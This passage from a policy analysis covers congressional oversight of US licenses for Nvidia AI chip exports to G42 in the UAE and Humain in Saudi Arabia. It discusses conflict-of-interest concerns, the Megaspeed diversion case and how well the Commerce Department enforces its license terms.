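The administration replied that the UAE agreement had safeguards but did not answer questions about the Saudi deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the published framework mentioned security standards without listing them.

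### What members said about the November approvals

In a letter dated June 23, 2026, seven months after the approval, five senior Democrats asked five Republican chairmen to hold hearings. The letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, is one of the few from Congress to mention G42's 35,000 chips. The Democrats wrote that the administration had authorized the sale even though US national security officials feared China could access the chips. They did not mention Humain, the license conditions or how BIS would check compliance, so they were objecting to the sale itself.

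Earlier, on February 5, 2026, Warren had asked for a Senate vote on a resolution condemning the chip sales to the UAE, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). The resolution called for reversing the decision to allow the sales. It would have put political pressure on Commerce but would not have canceled a license, and it does not appear to have passed.

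Six days later, 15 House members asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate, in a letter published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). They wrote that President Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips to the UAE in May 2025, including 100,000 for G42. Those numbers come from press reports on a draft agreement, and BIS did not license any chips to G42 under it until November.

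The questions in the letter are more precise. The members wanted to know:

- whether BIS had shared the license applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy in good time
- whether career staff or political appointees had made the final decisions
- whether any agency had formally objected
- whether BIS had a consistent policy, based on risk assessments, before it issued any licenses.

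The answers would help show whether experts had examined the conditions or officials had written them quickly to fit a decision already made. The inspector general does not appear to have announced a review.

### Helberg's answers in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee heard from Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's proposed monitoring system. A Democratic congresswoman asked him about G42's past ties to China. According to MEXC's repost, he said that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut them, and that the US government had done "very thorough due diligence". He added that the UAE government had taken "verifiable steps" whenever Washington raised a concern.

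Some steps, such as removing Huawei equipment or selling ByteDance shares, are easy to verify. But Helberg's answer about past ties does not cover future customers, who are much harder to check.

Helberg also called the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year "obviously substantial" and said he knew of no plans to authorize more. Less than five months later, BIS let G42 buy chips without a license or a numerical limit. Helberg works for the State Department, and Commerce makes these rules, so his assurances did not bind BIS.

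### World Liberty Financial and the impartiality of the enforcer

BIS decides for itself whether to inspect a site, delay a license or blacklist a company. Enforcement of the conditions therefore depends on its willingness to punish a breach. Democrats argue that a business tie between the president's family and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, makes punishment less likely.

The tie is an investment in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump founded with his sons and two sons of his envoy Steve Witkoff. The Wall Street Journal reported on January 31, 2026, that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, people working for Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats, about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated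 with Witkoff. Two G42 executives also joined World Liberty's five-member board, alongside one of Trump's sons.

When members raised the investment at the February hearing, Helberg said they were assuming that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He called that assumption "totally not true because we want to export AI chips".

Some evidence supports his position. Saudi Arabia's Humain received an approval of the same size on the same day, although the World Liberty stake was Emirati. The Biden administration had also supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes, so US interest in the company predated the investment. But Microsoft ran the site in that arrangement, whereas the Trump administration let G42 buy chips itself.

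A general wish to export chips is a weaker explanation for the July 2026 rule, because the rule helped the UAE but left Saudi Arabia under the old requirements. Commerce gave other reasons for the rule, including the UAE's help during the Iran war and its investments in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The public evidence of influence consists of payments, board seats and timing, and does not show that anyone exchanged chips for the investment.

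Helberg's reply also concerns only the decision to sell. Suppose a BIS officer found in 2027 that G42 had rented 1,000 GPUs to a disguised Chinese company. The officer's superiors would know that a severe penalty would hurt a business partner of the president's family, and they might hesitate even if nobody asked them to. No evidence has emerged that BIS has overlooked a breach by G42, but the stake gives outsiders a reason to doubt an announcement that G42 is complying with its license terms.

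Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, also demanded records from World Liberty, according to The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026). In a February letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren asked the Treasury Department to review the UAE stake in the company as a foreign investment. As members of the minority, neither could force the company to answer.

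### Reactions to the July 2026 rule

Warren called the July rule a "corrupt deal" on the day BIS announced it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify. She also repeated the Democrats' June request for hearings on the president's cryptocurrency holdings, so that request had evidently failed.

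Her August 5 letter to Lutnick, also on the Senate Banking Committee's website, said more about enforcement. Citing Politico, she wrote that the administration had overruled Commerce staff who warned that technology could be diverted to China. She pointed out that the UAE was the only country in its new group, A:5, that belonged to none of the international export control regimes, whose members coordinate their restrictions. In one of her seven questions, she asked whether Commerce had analyzed the risk of Chinese military or intelligence agencies gaining access to G42's chips.

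Freifeld reported for Reuters that licenses for companies like G42 had caused arguments inside the administration, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new system did not allow for that debate.

On August 19, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote in a letter that they had "significant concerns" about whether G42's safeguards were sufficient (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked which changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded Commerce that the risk of diversion was gone, and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Those agreements may contain the anti-diversion terms that people described to Bloomberg in November 2025.

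The two members set a September 2 deadline for a reply, but none appears to have been published. The members also said that Kessler had testified in July that he had never discussed UAE export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family, but had not said whether Lutnick had.

### Republican views

Republicans in Congress were generally more critical of chip sales to China than of sales to the Gulf. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks joined Warren in asking Lutnick to pause and review all licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). The request did not cover the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but the senators' reasoning would also apply there. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial interest in the outcome. Much of the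 public evidence about G42's controls comes from G42 itself.

Other Republicans wanted to limit the administration's discretion. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill on chip export licenses with 15 Republican co-sponsors. Roll Call (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would make it harder for Trump to compete with China. Mast answered that the bill supported what Trump was already doing to limit chip sales. Neither was talking about G42 or Humain, but Sacks's position helps explain why the White House preferred terms it could negotiate and change itself.

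Before the approvals, John Moolenaar of the House China committee made the clearest Republican demand about the Gulf, asking for "verifiable guardrails". Because the conditions are secret, the public can't tell whether he got them. In the autumn of 2025, Robert Mogielnicki wrote in AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* that concern about Chinese influence in the Gulf was bipartisan. He added that supporters of an "America First" policy were unlikely to prioritize other countries' progress in AI.

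### Requests for files and pending bills

On July 23, 2026, Warren invoked her legal power as a ranking minority member to obtain export control files, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She argued that Commerce's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had weakened checks on chip factories such as TSMC's, which had once made chips for a Huawei front company. She did not use the power to ask about the Gulf licenses.

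Warren, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove did not ask for the text of the November licenses in any of their published letters. A member could have requested it privately, but a public request would have shown whether Commerce was willing to comply.

The table lists the main measures that could affect chips in the Gulf. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
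|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require security mechanisms for advanced chips | Introduced by Senators Cotton and Warren, and still pending in July 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Passed the Senate in a defense bill in October 2025, then introduced separately in November |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, and Mast's House bill on chip licenses | Tighten control over chip exports that could strengthen China | Mast's bill advanced in committee in January 2026 |
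| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Make BIS presume that it should deny exports of sensitive technology | Debated in committee in April 2026 |
| Resolution on the UAE sales | Condemn the sales and call for their reversal | Warren sought a vote in February 2026 |

The Chip Security Act would do the most to help BIS find missing hardware in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but it would not help identify customers who disguise who they are. The licensing bill comes from Michael McCaul, a former Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. McCaul, 2026), he presented it as a way to keep technology from US adversaries. For now, stricter reviews of license applications could affect Humain but not G42.

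BIS acted on remote access before Congress did. On November 12, 2026, a group of senators urged Commerce to close gaps in the rules on remote access and smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS's rule took effect a week later, probably too soon for the letter to have caused it.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

In November 2026, Congress turned to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers with Nvidia chips. The case had no direct connection to the Gulf. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. The case became a scandal after news broke of personal ties between the chief executives of Nvidia and Megaspeed.

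The sequence of events, as told by EconoTimes and by Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*, is a rare public record of how BIS handles a suspected diversion:

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators request records from Nvidia.
- **June 2025:** US and Singaporean officials inspect a Megaspeed site and interview its chief executive. Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list.
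- **August 2025:** Nvidia's general counsel contacts the BIS investigators.
- **November 23, 2026:** Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List.

Commerce took about 17 months after the inspection to blacklist the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to do so. In a letter about the case, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite a Fortune article on $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, more than seven times the rough value of either G42's or Humain's allotment.

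Part of the delay may be justified, because the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June inspection and prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect. Commerce has not publicly given that explanation. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have blacklisted Megaspeed when the investigation began.

Meeks and Kamlager-Dove opened an inquiry on November 19 into whether Nvidia had influenced the Megaspeed investigation. Nvidia had told BIS investigators that Kessler said the company could communicate with them, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). A Commerce official later told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and had instructed the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". Nvidia's lawyer testified that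 he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a blacklisting. The Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

Democrats also raised Lutnick's family finances. Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm he led until 2025, held hundreds of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares when the scandal began, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats. Lutnick had transferred his interest in the firm to trusts for his adult children. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) announced that Zoe Lofgren had asked the Commerce Department's inspector general in December to investigate conflicts of interest involving Nvidia.

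Unlike the World Liberty dispute, this argument would apply to Humain as much as to G42, because both plan to buy from Nvidia. It is weaker in one respect, since losing a single customer would barely affect the value of Nvidia's shares.

Republicans joined the criticism this time. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce. Mast and Moolenaar questioned whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia and Commerce for briefings, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. A White House official said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

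The case is also relevant to Sacks's claim that server racks are too bulky to smuggle. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips to China (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells US Senate 'computers were smuggled' to China*).

For the G42 and Humain licenses, the most worrying part of the Megaspeed case is the delay after the inspection. BIS noticed the suspicious activity, sent officers and questioned the chief executive, but Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for more than a year. Nvidia stopped selling to it much sooner. If the same thing happened in the Gulf, a supplier's refusal to sell could stop later shipments while officials were still arguing.

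Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20, when he said the United States was not allowing data centers to go to other countries "because China will take all of them". Taken literally, that would rule out the projects his administration had approved in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. EconoTimes reported that he threatened "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

### Democratic control from January 2027

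Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers a few weeks later. Their senior members will then lead committees and be able to schedule hearings and issue subpoenas, which would help them obtain internal emails or testimony from companies.

Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office says she plans to investigate the UAE chip deal as chair of the South and Central Asia Subcommittee. Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to lead the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. A general cut could backfire by reducing the number of officers who can visit data centers, but a cut to Lutnick's own office would avoid that problem.

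New laws would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, but a congressional inquiry would not, so the public may learn more about the November licenses in 2027 even if the rules stay the same. Close questioning in Congress would also give G42 more reason to keep its controls in place before its exemption expires in April.

### Whether secret terms can deter

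Few analysts have written directly about the November licenses. The main ones are Mogielnicki, who discussed the size of the allotments; Soliman, whose memo supports the approvals and calls for publishing the terms; and the two groups of critics at the American Security Project and Just Security. Other work on the Gulf covers the larger deals or predates the licenses.

American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* supports selling AI technology to the Gulf but says the security and reporting requirements are unclear. It recommends that BIS clarify them, perhaps using proposals from experts at the Carnegie Endowment. Those proposals include following US cybersecurity standards, reporting on security measures and closing loopholes in export controls.

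Secret license terms can still deter G42 and Humain, which should know their own duties, but only if the companies expect BIS to enforce them. Cotton asked why Commerce had blacklisted Megaspeed only after the scandal became public. If Commerce acted because of the publicity, secret terms are a weaker deterrent.

### Staff and the willingness to act

American Security Project also argues that BIS lacks the resources to enforce the requirements. It cites layoffs in 2025, a $20 million budget cut, and a 2022 estimate by the think tank CSIS that BIS needed another $25 million to modernize. It urged Congress to approve most or all of an increase in BIS's budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal 2026. BIS received $235 million, about half the requested increase.

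BIS may have problems besides money. In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren cited trade press reports of dysfunction and low morale at BIS. Kessler told Congress that month that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever", but both parties pressed him about gaps in enforcement, according to Legis1.

More officers would improve the chance of finding a breach in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but they could not make the department's leaders punish it. In the Megaspeed case, BIS had enough people to inspect the site, and the long delay came after the inspection.

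### Chips that a foreign company owns

Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that Washington gave up too much control with the July rule. They write that the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf. This could make it harder to prevent the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model, which thieves can copy without taking any chips.

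Defenders of the arrangement point to the reported promise that G42 will become an American company. A Just Security article acknowledges that this would give Washington more oversight, but it finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

In CSIS's January 2025 study *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, Emirati officials said they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties. The study also found that China was putting heavy pressure on the UAE to preserve Chinese influence there. The UAE embassy had helped arrange the researchers' meetings, so they probably heard the official position more often than doubts about it.

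Inspections also work differently when a state-linked company owns the chips. Singapore's officials, who are separate from Megaspeed, could help inspect it. In Abu Dhabi, BIS would want to inspect G42, which the national security adviser chairs. An Emirati official who helped find a breach there would be helping to expose one of the most powerful people in the country.

### American leverage and the Chinese alternative

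Supporters of the sales count on the Gulf's need for more chips to give Washington leverage. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply advanced chips in large numbers, so it can demand concessions and should impose clear conditions on both countries' companies. An article in Just Security agrees that the United States had this advantage and calls control over computing power one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, but says the administration gave it away for very little.

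At a Carnegie Endowment event in May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said that Gulf countries were trying to make their capital and energy indispensable to the AI industry, as Bhakta (2026) reported. If American AI companies come to rely on data centers in Abu Dhabi, cutting off the UAE's chip supply would hurt them too. The threat to do so would then be less credible than the UAE's dependence on American chips alone suggests.

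Other supporters warn that refusing to sell would help China. The American Security Project argues that broad export controls ceded influence in the Middle East to China and encouraged it to build its own chip industry. Chinese systems in the Gulf could also be used for surveillance. Soliman hopes clear US standards will lead emerging markets to choose American technology.

This argument conflicts with the one about leverage. If China can't supply enough good chips, as Lawfare's analysis holds, G42 and Humain could not easily replace American ones, and Washington could insist on strict conditions. If China can supply them, the threat of a cutoff is weaker and strict conditions might drive the companies away. Both arguments could be partly right if American leverage is strong now but weakens as Chinese factories improve. In that case, Washington would do best to secure inspection and reporting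 rights early, in agreements that outlast the individual licenses.

The Gulf states are already investing in alternatives to American technology companies. According to Just Security, MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a Paris data center project with the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. These investments could reduce the Gulf's reliance on American AI companies, but they would do less to reduce its reliance on American chips, because a large data center in Paris would probably need them too.
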